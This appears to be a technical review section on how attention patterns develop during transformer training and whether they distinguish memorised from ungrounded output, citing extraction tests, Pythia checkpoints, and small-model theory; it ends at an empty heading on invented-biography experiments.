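# Attention during training and the difference between memorised and ungrounded output in language models

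## What memorised and ungrounded output are, and how attention is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Nearly all large ones, including those behind chatbots, use the transformer, a neural-network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Developers train a transformer on a very large body of text. The trained model may then reproduce a passage from that text word for word, state a fact from it in new wording, or state something the text never supported, and all three can look alike to a reader. Researchers usually call the copying memorisation and the unsupported statement hallucination. Memorisation can expose private data and raise copyright questions, while hallucination can mislead readers.

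Transformers use attention to gather information from earlier words. Attention interests researchers because they can read it directly. For every word a model produces, each of its attention units yields a list of shares, one for each earlier word. These shares have no useful pattern before training but develop one as training goes on. The question is whether that pattern, or the way it develops, explains or at least indicates which kind of output a model produces.

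### Next-token prediction, layers and heads

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Trott explains in *How a model got its weights* that the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. To write text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

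The training loss has no term for truth, so predicting a sentence that occurs often in the training text lowers the loss whether the sentence is true or false.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that a stack of layers updates in sequence. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. Researchers think that much of the model's factual association is stored in the MLPs. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models ranging from 6 layers of 8 heads, or 48 heads in all, to 36 layers of 40 heads, or 1,440. In many transformers, the MLP works on what the heads in the same layer have just gathered, but in Pythia the heads and the MLP run in parallel, so what a head gathers can reach only the MLPs in later layers.

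What a head computes fits into one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The head derives three vectors from the current vector at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. It does so by multiplying with three matrices that training has set. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked in rows. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Without that division the scores would tend to grow with d, and the next operation would push nearly all the weight onto one position. That operation, softmax, turns scores into shares:

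αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The αᵢⱼ are the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so that three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and a further matrix carries the mixture into the vector at position i. A mask keeps the weight on later positions at zero, since otherwise the model could read the very token it has to predict. (A position may also give weight to itself.)

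The positions j are all in the prompt or the text the model has written so far, never in a training document. When a model copies a licence text from its training data, no head attends to the original, which remains only through its effect on the parameters. So attention weights can affect memorised or ungrounded output only indirectly, by determining what information from the prompt the parameters are applied to.

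### Four kinds of output

Memorised output reproduces a training passage word for word, or nearly so. For example, a model given the opening of a common software licence continues with the next hundred words exactly. A recalled fact comes in wording that need not match any training passage, as when a model answers a question about the Space Needle with "You'll find it in Seattle". Guessed text also matches a training passage, but a pattern or repetition in the prompt makes it predictable. For example, a model continues "17, 18, 19" with "20, 21, 22", a run that appears somewhere in any large corpus. Ungrounded output is a specific claim that the training data does not support. Asked when a minor provincial architect was born, a model may well reply "4 March 1911" even though no training document gives the date.

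An ungrounded claim can be true. If the architect happened to be born on 4 March 1911, the model's claim would be correct but still unsupported. When a model repeats a popular myth, its claim is false but has plenty of support in its training data. Experiments commonly score answers as right or wrong against a reference, so their count of false answers can include supported ones and leave out ungrounded ones that happen to be true. The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction further. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) apply it to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated by a model without reliable grounding.

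Output can be supported by the prompt or by the training data. Suppose a user pastes in the minutes of a Tuesday meeting and asks for a summary. A summary that moves the meeting to Thursday lacks support in the prompt. So does one that correctly adds that the town hall where the committee met dates from 1890, although the training data may support that very well. If the minutes mention a fictitious person, a summary that repeats the name has support in the prompt but none in the training data. The distinction matters for studying attention because a researcher can check how much weight falls on the word "Tuesday" in the prompt, whereas support in the training data has no position there to check. In this report, "ungrounded" without qualification means not supported by the training data.

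Memorisation and hallucination are not two ends of one scale either. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) say that developers want a model to memorise factual details so that it does not make up plausible but wrong ones. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally demonstrated this benefit.

### Labelling an output as memorised

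The usual test for memorised output follows the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s under greedy decoding when given p. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

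Biderman and colleagues set k at 32 and asked for the next 32 tokens, and a passage that passes is 32-extractable. They also computed a graded memorisation score, where S is the training sequence and G what the model generates:

score = (1/32) Σᵢ 1(S₃₂₊ᵢ = G₃₂₊ᵢ), for i from 1 to 32

The term in the sum is 1 where the two tokens agree and 0 where they differ. Because tokens are compared position by position, a near-copy can score lower than a passage that names the wrong person and the wrong country. In one of the paper's made-up ten-token examples, the model writes "John Doe and he" instead of "Jane Doe and she", and "Kingdom" instead of "States", and still scores 0.7. In another, it swaps two words and inserts a third, which shifts the rest of the sentence by one position and lowers the score to 0.3.

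The team also checked only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, because running the whole training text through a model once takes about a third of the computation that training took. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) takes its memorised passages from the data the team released for the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, and sorts them by probable origin into the three groups named in its title.

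A failed extraction test is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450. Greedy decoding also misses some memorised passages that can be extracted by sampling many continuations. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports greedy extraction rates of 0.76 per cent for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 per cent at 2.8 billion and 3.07 per cent at 12 billion. These rates underestimate memorisation more for larger models and for text that is repeated more often. Any group of "non-memorised" passages therefore probably includes some memorised ones, which would shrink any measured difference in attention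 between the groups.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model memorised a passage, because it may have guessed the text. Carlini's team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different scrape of the web. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases.

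Counting alone can predict much of ordinary text. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a predictor without a neural network. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in a corpus and looks up what followed. On human-written documents, after the team had removed overlapping documents from the corpus, it predicted the next token correctly 47 per cent of the time, and more than 75 per cent of the time when the matching ending was at least 15 tokens long. If correct predictions were independent, 32 in a row at 75 per cent each would occur about once in ten thousand tries. They are far from independent in lists, licences and page footers, so a verbatim match is the weakest evidence of memorisation there.

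The most direct way to test whether a passage came from its training copy is to delete the copy and train again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model completed from the first. They then removed those sequences from the data and trained new models. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences when only exact copies were removed, and about 1 per cent when a stricter filter also removed partial matches. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explained much of the completion that remained after exact copies were removed, and patterns such as counting explained the rest. The paper therefore uses "completion" for producing the text and "extraction" for completion plus proof that the text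 was in the training set. Even that proof does not identify which document was the source. Templates can also be mistaken for memorisation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which urges researchers to study training and not only its end product, note that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often the reconstruction of templated text.

Few groups can afford to retrain models, so researchers count how often a passage occurs instead. Carlini's team found that the share of extractable passages rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. In naturally collected text, however, the number of copies is related to other properties of a passage, so researchers cannot tell whether a model completes a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it was repeated. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Hubble* by randomising the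 number of copies. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each, after deleting 7,540 documents that already matched. The insertions made up only 0.08 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. The texts inserted zero times show how well the model does by guessing, which provides a baseline for the rest.

### Searching the training data for support

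To call an output ungrounded, a researcher has to show that something is absent from the training data. That requires searching all of it, which for a modern model means trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues made such searches fast with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted endings are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The four that begin with "a" are adjacent, so the program can count the occurrences of "a" by finding only the first and last of them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this method counts any phrase in about 20 milliseconds. The team indexed four open corpora this way, including the Pile, Pythia's training data.

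*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to search from a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim anywhere in the 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens), keeps the longer and rarer ones, and shows the documents around them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool shows web pages containing those words. A reader can then judge whether the pages are reliable and whether they use the phrase in the same sense as the answer.

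Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. For example, the phrase "born on 4 March 1911" surely occurs in many documents about other people, none of which supports the claim about the architect. A missing match is also inconclusive, because a document may state the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of verbatim search on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token windows, but beyond 15 tokens it fell some 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed variable broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

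A program can apply the 32-extractable test for memorisation to millions of passages. Labelling output as ungrounded requires a search and then a judgement about the results, unless the experimenter wrote the training data and so knows what it contains.

### Why the data and the checkpoints have to be public

Outsiders cannot do this labelling when a model's training data is secret, as it usually is for commercial models. The same problem applies to many models described as open, because their developers release the final parameters but not the data. Researchers call these models open-weight rather than fully open.

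To study how attention develops, researchers also need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Pythia, a set of 16 models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, was designed for this. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps and one from every thousand steps after that. All the models were trained on their data in the same order, and Biderman and colleagues published a tool that reconstructs which text was used at each step, so a researcher can compare a head just before and just after the model was trained on a given passage. Half of the models were trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. That copy has 207 billion tokens and training ran for about 300 billion, so the models were trained on it roughly one and a half times, and a passage that appears once in the corpus may have been used twice.

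Pythia is old and small by current standards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data mixes and all the intermediate checkpoints for a more recent, fully open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A full search of a corpus that large for 32-extractable passages at every checkpoint takes far more work than it did for Pythia, so the evidence from real pretraining relies mainly on the older models.

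The checkpoint from before training is useful because an attention pattern that already appears at step zero is not evidence of learning. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which other interpretability methods produced plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random parameters.

### Four measures of attention

The attention share on a group of tokens is the sum of the attention weights on those tokens. Entity attention is the share on the name that a question is about, measured as the model produces its answer. For example, if a head gives weights of 0.20 and 0.15 to the two tokens of a surname, its entity attention is 0.35.

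Attention entropy condenses the whole list of weights into a single number:

H = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ

Attention entropy is 0 when one position receives all the attention and reaches its maximum, ln n nats, when n positions share it equally. Because this maximum rises with the number of positions, entropy is hard to compare across prompts of different lengths. The maximum also changes within a single test, rising from 3.47 nats at the 32nd token to 4.16 at the 64th, even if the head's behaviour stays the same.

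The sink share is the weight on an attention sink. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives much attention regardless of its content. Because a head's weights must add up to 1, the head must distribute that full weight even when no position holds useful information.

The induction score measures how much an attention head behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). To compute the score, the experimenter repeats a string of random tokens and averages the attention weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token just after its first occurrence. In "K T B … K", the second K should put its weight on T. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on patterns in ordinary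 language, so a score near 1 reflects only attention to the position to copy from. An induction head in the full sense must also raise the probability of the token it finds, which the attention weights alone do not show.

Sinks can make an entropy measurement misleading. A head might give 0.90 of its attention to the first token, the sink, and 0.01 to each of ten others. The first token contributes −0.90 ln 0.90, or 0.09, to the entropy, and the ten others together contribute −10 × 0.01 × ln 0.01, or 0.46. The total of about 0.56 nats is low, so the head looks sharply focused. Removing the first token and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 gives each of the ten 0.10. The entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten positions, because the remaining attention is spread evenly. A second head that gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.10 to a single other token has a raw entropy of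 0.33, not far from 0.56, but its entropy is exactly 0 with the sink removed.

The same mistake is possible when comparing checkpoints. If a head starts with equal weights on all eleven positions and only develops a sink, its entropy falls from 2.40 to 0.56, and someone who plots the decline may conclude that the head has learned to pick out the relevant word. Reporting the sink's share of attention alongside the entropy computed without the sink avoids this mistake.

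Averages can also mislead, because a mean over 1,440 heads can hide the two or three that matter. Testing each head separately risks false positives. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 72 heads would pass by chance even if none had a real effect.

### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

A well-known exchange in 2019 concerned whether attention weights explain what a network does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design, with an added attention layer, on tasks such as classifying texts and answering questions. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much removing a word changed the output. Jain and Wallace also constructed very different sets of weights for individual inputs that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that it is hard to regard the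 weights as the reason for a prediction if replacing them has so little effect on it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that no trained model had produced the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that normally produce them, one input at a time, which shows that alternatives exist in theory. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models towards unusual weights, then gave those weights, held fixed, to a simpler network. It performed worse with them than with the ordinary weights. They also found tasks on which equal weights for all words did about as well as learned ones, so there was nothing for attention to explain. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation must be the only possible one or just a plausible one. Neither side tested transformer language models, where attention is if anything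 harder to interpret. After a few layers, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so weight on the position of "Tuesday" is no longer simply weight on that word.

Part of the problem is that a head passes on the products αᵢⱼvⱼ, so a large weight on a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), therefore multiplied each weight by the length (norm) of the transformed vector it applies to. In BERT, an earlier transformer, separator marks and punctuation took large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. If the first token's vector in the sink example has length 0.05 and the other ten vectors each have length 2, the sink contributes 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The other ten together contribute 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 if their vectors point the same way, which is more than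 four times as much with a ninth of the weight.

Norms are a better measure, but they still describe what a head sends out, not what happens to it in later layers. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating (switching off) a head, a layer or a parameter to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Trott studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a very small Pythia model, two of the four heads in one layer began to put weight from the ambiguous word onto the word that settles its meaning, at about the same point in training as the model began to separate the meanings. Because this timing alone didn't show that the ability depended on the heads, Trott and a co-author ablated such heads at each checkpoint. This did more damage than ablating random heads, and it did none early in training, before the model had the ability. The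 damage was only partial, especially in larger models, where other heads do overlapping work. A weak effect from ablation can therefore mean either that a head is unimportant or that other heads make up for its loss.

Ablating a head removes its attention weights and its values together, so the result cannot show which mattered. Attention patching replaces only the attention patterns of one model or checkpoint with those of another. Suppose a late checkpoint completes a memorised passage and an early one does not. If the late checkpoint still completes the passage with the early patterns, the change in attention was not needed. If it fails, attention may have been responsible, or combining parts that never worked together may have broken the model in general. The experimenter must therefore also test the patched model on ordinary text.

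That check matters for memorised text because an ablation that destroys a memorised passage may have only made the model worse at language modelling in general. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments that exchanged internal states between models, a method related to patching. Over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on components for general language modelling.

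### Three claims to test

With these tools the question splits into three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that attention heads change at the checkpoints where memorised or ungrounded output appears, or that their attention weights differ while a model produces it. Observation is enough to support this claim, but such a correlation is weak evidence of a link. Almost everything in a network changes during training, and two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated.

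A second claim is that attention can be used to distinguish memorised from ungrounded output. If so, someone who sees only the attention weights behind a new output should be able to classify it more accurately than they could from a simpler clue, such as the probability the model gave to its own words. Testing this requires an experiment that applies the same measure to both kinds of output. Studies that compare memorised passages with other passages, or right answers with wrong ones, don't do this. A model may be highly confident both when it copies and when it invents, so an attention pattern that accompanies confidence would appear in both cases.

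The third claim is that attention causes the difference, so changing the attention weights alone would turn an ungrounded answer into a recalled fact or stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage. Testing this requires patching, ablation or a change to training, because correlations cannot establish causation, however many checkpoints they cover. The test must also show that the intervention left the rest of the model's language ability intact.

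## What theory and very small models show about how attention is learned

When a model has one or two layers and is trained on artificial data, researchers can follow every weight matrix throughout training and sometimes prove what training will do. But these models produce nothing like ordinary text. Most of the results concern how quickly attention patterns form, and only a few address memorised or false output.

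### How a matrix can store facts

A matrix can store a fact as an outer product, which is the matrix uvᵀ that results from multiplying a column vector u by a row vector vᵀ. Let e stand for the vector of a subject and u for the vector of an answer. The sum of three outer products then stores three capitals:

W = u_Paris e_Franceᵀ + u_Tokyo e_Japanᵀ + u_Lima e_Peruᵀ

To look up France, the model multiplies W by e_France:

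W e_France = u_Paris (e_France·e_France) + u_Tokyo (e_Japan·e_France) + u_Lima (e_Peru·e_France)

If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the first dot product is 1, the other two are 0, and the result is exactly u_Paris. If the subject vectors are only roughly at right angles, the other two dot products might be 0.1 and −0.05. The result is then u_Paris + 0.1 u_Tokyo − 0.05 u_Lima, which is still much closer to u_Paris than to any other answer vector.

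*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) showed that training produces matrices of this form. If the embeddings (the vectors for the tokens) stay fixed, each training step adds outer products to the matrix, weighted by how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose "Paris" always follows "France" in the data and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The step then adds u_Paris e_Franceᵀ with a weight proportional to 0.8. A head's query and key matrices can store pairs in the same way, but each of those pairs records which token should attend to which other token.

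Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many associations such a matrix can store. A matrix with d rows and d columns stores only d associations if the vectors are exactly perpendicular. With random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular, it stores about d², up to logarithmic factors, provided that no two subjects share an answer. Storage with random vectors therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but there is some interference between facts.

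### Why attention patterns can lag behind stored associations

Bietti's team trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences of characters. Most characters followed fixed statistics taken from Shakespeare, but a few were "triggers". Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed between sequences. To predict it, the model had to use an induction head to find the trigger's earlier occurrence. The model learned the fixed statistics quickly and the lookup more slowly.

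To find out why, the team froze different parts of a simplified model for the first 300 steps. The query and key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix, which turns an attended token into a prediction, had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn while attention was still almost uniform, because when a trigger recurs, the right character is always somewhere in the preceding text, and even an average over all positions contains a faint signal. Once the output matrix can use that signal, more attention to the right position lowers the loss, so the query and key matrices begin to learn.

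A model may therefore already have stored information even when its attention map is uniform at an early checkpoint. The accompanying proof covers three idealised training steps with frozen random embeddings and unlimited data. The experiment measured copying from the prompt, which is neither reciting memorised training text nor making an ungrounded claim.

### An early stage of plausible wrong answers

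Nichani and colleagues studied a task closer to answering factual questions. Each input contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among noise tokens, and a one-layer model has to produce the answer. They proved that the model can store the facts in either of two places. In one design, attention passes on the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. In the other, there is no MLP, and the attention heads' value and output matrices store the facts. "France" raises the score of every answer connected with France, and "capital" raises the score of every capital. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer that both words raise.

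In trained models, attention and MLP parameters could substitute for each other, as long as attention kept enough parameters to pick the subject and the relation out of the noise. A large attention weight on "France" therefore shows that a head has picked out the subject, but not whether the head or the MLP stores the fact.

The team then analysed how a simpler model learns the task. This model has a single attention head with no softmax, its embeddings are perpendicular, and the task has many more subjects than relations. Each relation therefore occurs in far more examples than any one subject, so the parameters for relations grow first while those for subjects stay near zero. At that stage the model answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital.

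The stage is visible in the loss curve. In a test with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss starts at ln 32, or 3.47, because the model gives all 32 answers equal probability. It levels off at ln 8, or 2.08, when the model has narrowed the choice to the eight answers that fit the relation, and then falls to zero. The test used only 16 subjects, whereas the theorem would require at least 128 with these settings. The same stage appeared with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings, so it does not seem to depend on the exact assumptions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends the theory to a model with both attention and an MLP, non-perpendicular embeddings and a limited number of training examples.

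Nichani's team describes the middle stage as hallucination, and the wrong capitals are ungrounded. Attention to the subject is close to zero at this point, but so are the parameters that would turn the name into an answer, which means that more attention to "France" would not by itself produce "Paris". The stage ends without intervention because every fact in the test is in the training data. This stage may help explain a plateau in larger models trained on invented biographies, but it does not explain why a fully trained model invents a birth date for someone its training data never mentions.

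### Heads that first learn the same pattern

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) found that the heads in a layer did not each take on a different job from the start. In the paper's artificial sequences, the next token depends on the previous twelve, which are split into three groups of four, each with a different amount of influence. A one-layer model with three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group.

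All three heads started with uniform attention. By step 60 they had all concentrated on the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. In matching stages, the model's predictions resembled those of a model that could see only four tokens back, then eight, then twelve. The team concluded that the model learns each attention pattern together with the matrix that uses it. In Bietti and colleagues' task the model learned the output matrix first, so the order seems to depend on the task.

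Heads with nearly the same parameters receive nearly the same updates, so they all begin by learning the strongest pattern, which reduces the loss fastest. Once they have learned it, the small differences between them grow and one head starts to learn the next pattern. While that head still gives some weight to the old positions, the other heads adjust their value matrices to cancel its unwanted contribution. When the researchers gave the heads identical starting parameters, the model learned only the first pattern.

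The proofs concern a simpler regression problem with uncorrelated inputs, unlimited data, one relevant position per group, a clear order of importance and attention that depends on position alone. They guarantee only that the real heads stay close to the idealised path for a limited time. In the experiments, however, the stages still appeared after changes to the order of importance, the optimiser and the overlap between groups.

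With less training data, the model completed fewer stages and stopped at simpler predictors that used only the most influential positions. With 600 samples, it concentrated on the first two patterns and gave the third very little weight, even when the matrices that process the attended tokens had fitted noise in the training data. Yüksel and colleagues did not test for memorised output, and overfitting is not the same as reproducing a passage. But their result shows that a model can fit noise while its attention patterns keep a clean, general structure.

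### From focused to diluted attention

Attention does not always sharpen steadily during training. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a four-stage cycle in a one-layer model without an MLP. They trained it on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and one token is much more common than the rest.

1. The token embeddings and the output matrix line up along a single direction, which the token frequencies determine. The query and key matrices barely change, because their gradient is zero when all parameters are zero and stays tiny close to that point.
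2. The query and key matrices grow exponentially, and every token gives more attention to the most common one. This is the focus stage.
3. The growth of attention feeds back into the embeddings. The embedding of the common token and those of the rarer ones move in opposite directions, and the rarer tokens give the common one less attention. This is the dilution stage.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open up a new direction in the embeddings, so the model can begin to tell them apart. The cycle then starts again with the next most common token.

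In one experiment the four tokens made up 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent of the data. Between steps 350 and 550, all positions attended more to the most common token. Afterwards that token attended mainly to itself, and the other tokens attended to it less. The team also trained the same simple model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories. There the attention of the token "continue" was first diluted, then focused on blank space, then diluted again and finally focused on the token itself.

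The theory assumes very small starting parameters, unlimited data and very long sequences, and its account of the last stage uses a vocabulary of three tokens. It leaves out multiple heads and layers. Chen and colleagues measured attention, embeddings and loss, so their claims are about learning, not about memorised or ungrounded output. Their findings still complicate the interpretation of attention entropy, because it can fall and rise again between checkpoints due to word frequencies alone. A change in entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model has just memorised something or begun to produce ungrounded output.

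### Sudden learning when heads find the right positions

Some attention patterns appear suddenly after a long period of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a one-layer model 16 random bits and trained it to produce 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule is hard to learn piece by piece because knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output.

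The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned one more output bit. During one of these drops, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, attention entropy fell sharply in two of the eight heads, which went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant input bits.

To test whether attention had caused the delay, the team added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions before the softmax. The model then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Evidently, calculating the answer was easy and finding the right positions had caused the delay.

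A second task used cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. The pattern was simple but harder to find in longer rows. Without the bonus, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells, but the bonus shortened the plateau to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

The group also patched attention patterns between neighbouring checkpoints of small Pythia models. Copying patterns from just after a model acquired a skill, such as repeating a sequence in the prompt, into the checkpoint just before largely produced that skill in the earlier checkpoint. They patched 16 heads chosen for their effect on the prompt being tested, which makes a large effect more likely.

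The bonus and the patching give causal evidence that attention can hold back learning. But the skills involve finding information in the prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether supplying an attention pattern makes a model reproduce a training passage or stop inventing facts. They also note that patterns that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently from the fixed-position patterns in their artificial tasks.

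### Where a small model stores memorised sequences

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied memorised output using 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which they showed to the model far more often than others. Because the bits are random, no general pattern can predict them, so there is no need to separate memorised text from guessed text. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted at least 90 per cent of its bits correctly, given the true bits before each one. This is a looser test than extraction, where a model has to continue from its own output.

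Their one-layer models have an attention layer followed by an MLP. When the researchers set all attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences. This shows little more than that attention is necessary, because without it the MLP receives no information about the earlier bits and cannot identify the current sequence.

In a more informative experiment, the team trained models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and then on a new set for another 40,000. The final models could recall the new set but could no longer recall the old one. The researchers then combined the final attention parameters with the MLP saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. Most sequence-specific information therefore appears to be in the MLP, while what the attention layer learns transfers from one set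 of sequences to another. Better-than-chance prediction is short of full recall, though, so the attention parameters may also hold some sequence-specific information. The swap also exchanged the value matrices along with the query and key matrices, so it does not test attention patterns alone.

The attention maps suggest that attention's transferable role is to give the MLP a steady signature of the sequence. They show vertical stripes, meaning that a head reads from the same few positions throughout the sequence. Even early in training, a simple linear classifier could use the attention output to identify, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing. Its accuracy stayed well below 50 per cent when it used the MLP's output.

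The stripes fall in similar places for different sequences, so the attention map alone shows how the model identifies sequences in general, but very little about whether the MLP has stored a particular one.

Attention does affect how fast models memorise. After the switch, the models memorised the new sequences faster than they had the first set, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of them after a single exposure. In another experiment, the team copied a model at several points during training, froze each copy's attention and trained only its MLP on new sequences. The better the frozen attention output distinguished between sequences, the more accurately the copy learned them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention learns a reusable way to identify sequences, which makes each one easier to store. It is uncertain whether attention and the MLP split identification and storage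 in the same way for language, since a model trained on text can also use grammar and meaning.

### How a one-layer model comes to encode truth

A model that has stored a fact can also use it to check a statement. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of statements, each made up of a subject and an attribute, such as "France, Paris; Churchill, British". In 99 per cent of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model can therefore treat a false first statement as a sign that the second is probably false too.

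The one-layer model, which had a single head and no MLP, learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and kept predicting the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, its internal vectors began to separate true from false first statements, so a linear classifier could tell them apart. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

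The mechanism depends on cancellation. Attention averages the subject and the attribute of the first statement. The value matrix turns the subject into its correct attribute minus the subject itself, and turns the attribute into its correct subject minus the attribute itself. With all strengths set to 1, the two contributions add up as follows:

- "France, Paris" gives (u_Paris − e_France) + (e_France − u_Paris) = 0
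- "France, Rome" gives (u_Paris − e_France) + (e_Italy − u_Rome), a vector of length 2

The model then normalises the whole vector by dividing it by its length. Suppose the part that predicts the second attribute has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest. After a true statement, this part stays the same length, but after a false one it shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the prediction becomes less certain. The team proved that a linear classifier needs this normalisation step to separate true statements from false ones.

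In the version analysed mathematically, the attention weights are fixed to be equal, so they are identical for true and false statements. The model still distinguishes the two, which is a counterexample to the idea that such a difference must be visible in attention weights. Learned attention can nevertheless affect whether the model separates true from false statements. When every training pair was true, the separation emerged with fixed attention but not when the model could also learn its query and key matrices. It then quickly learned to attend only to the current token, which cut off the information about the first statement.

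"True" here means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so the encoding reflects support in that data rather than facts in the world. But the experiment only tests how a model reacts to a false statement in its prompt about a subject it knows. It doesn't test whether the model can recognise its own ungrounded claims.

Ravfogel and colleagues also assume that falsehoods cluster. In a collection of annotated news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on simple factual sentences, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, putting two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than putting two true ones there. This fits the hypothesis but does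 not show that Llama uses the same cancellation. They present the small model as a proof of concept.

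## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

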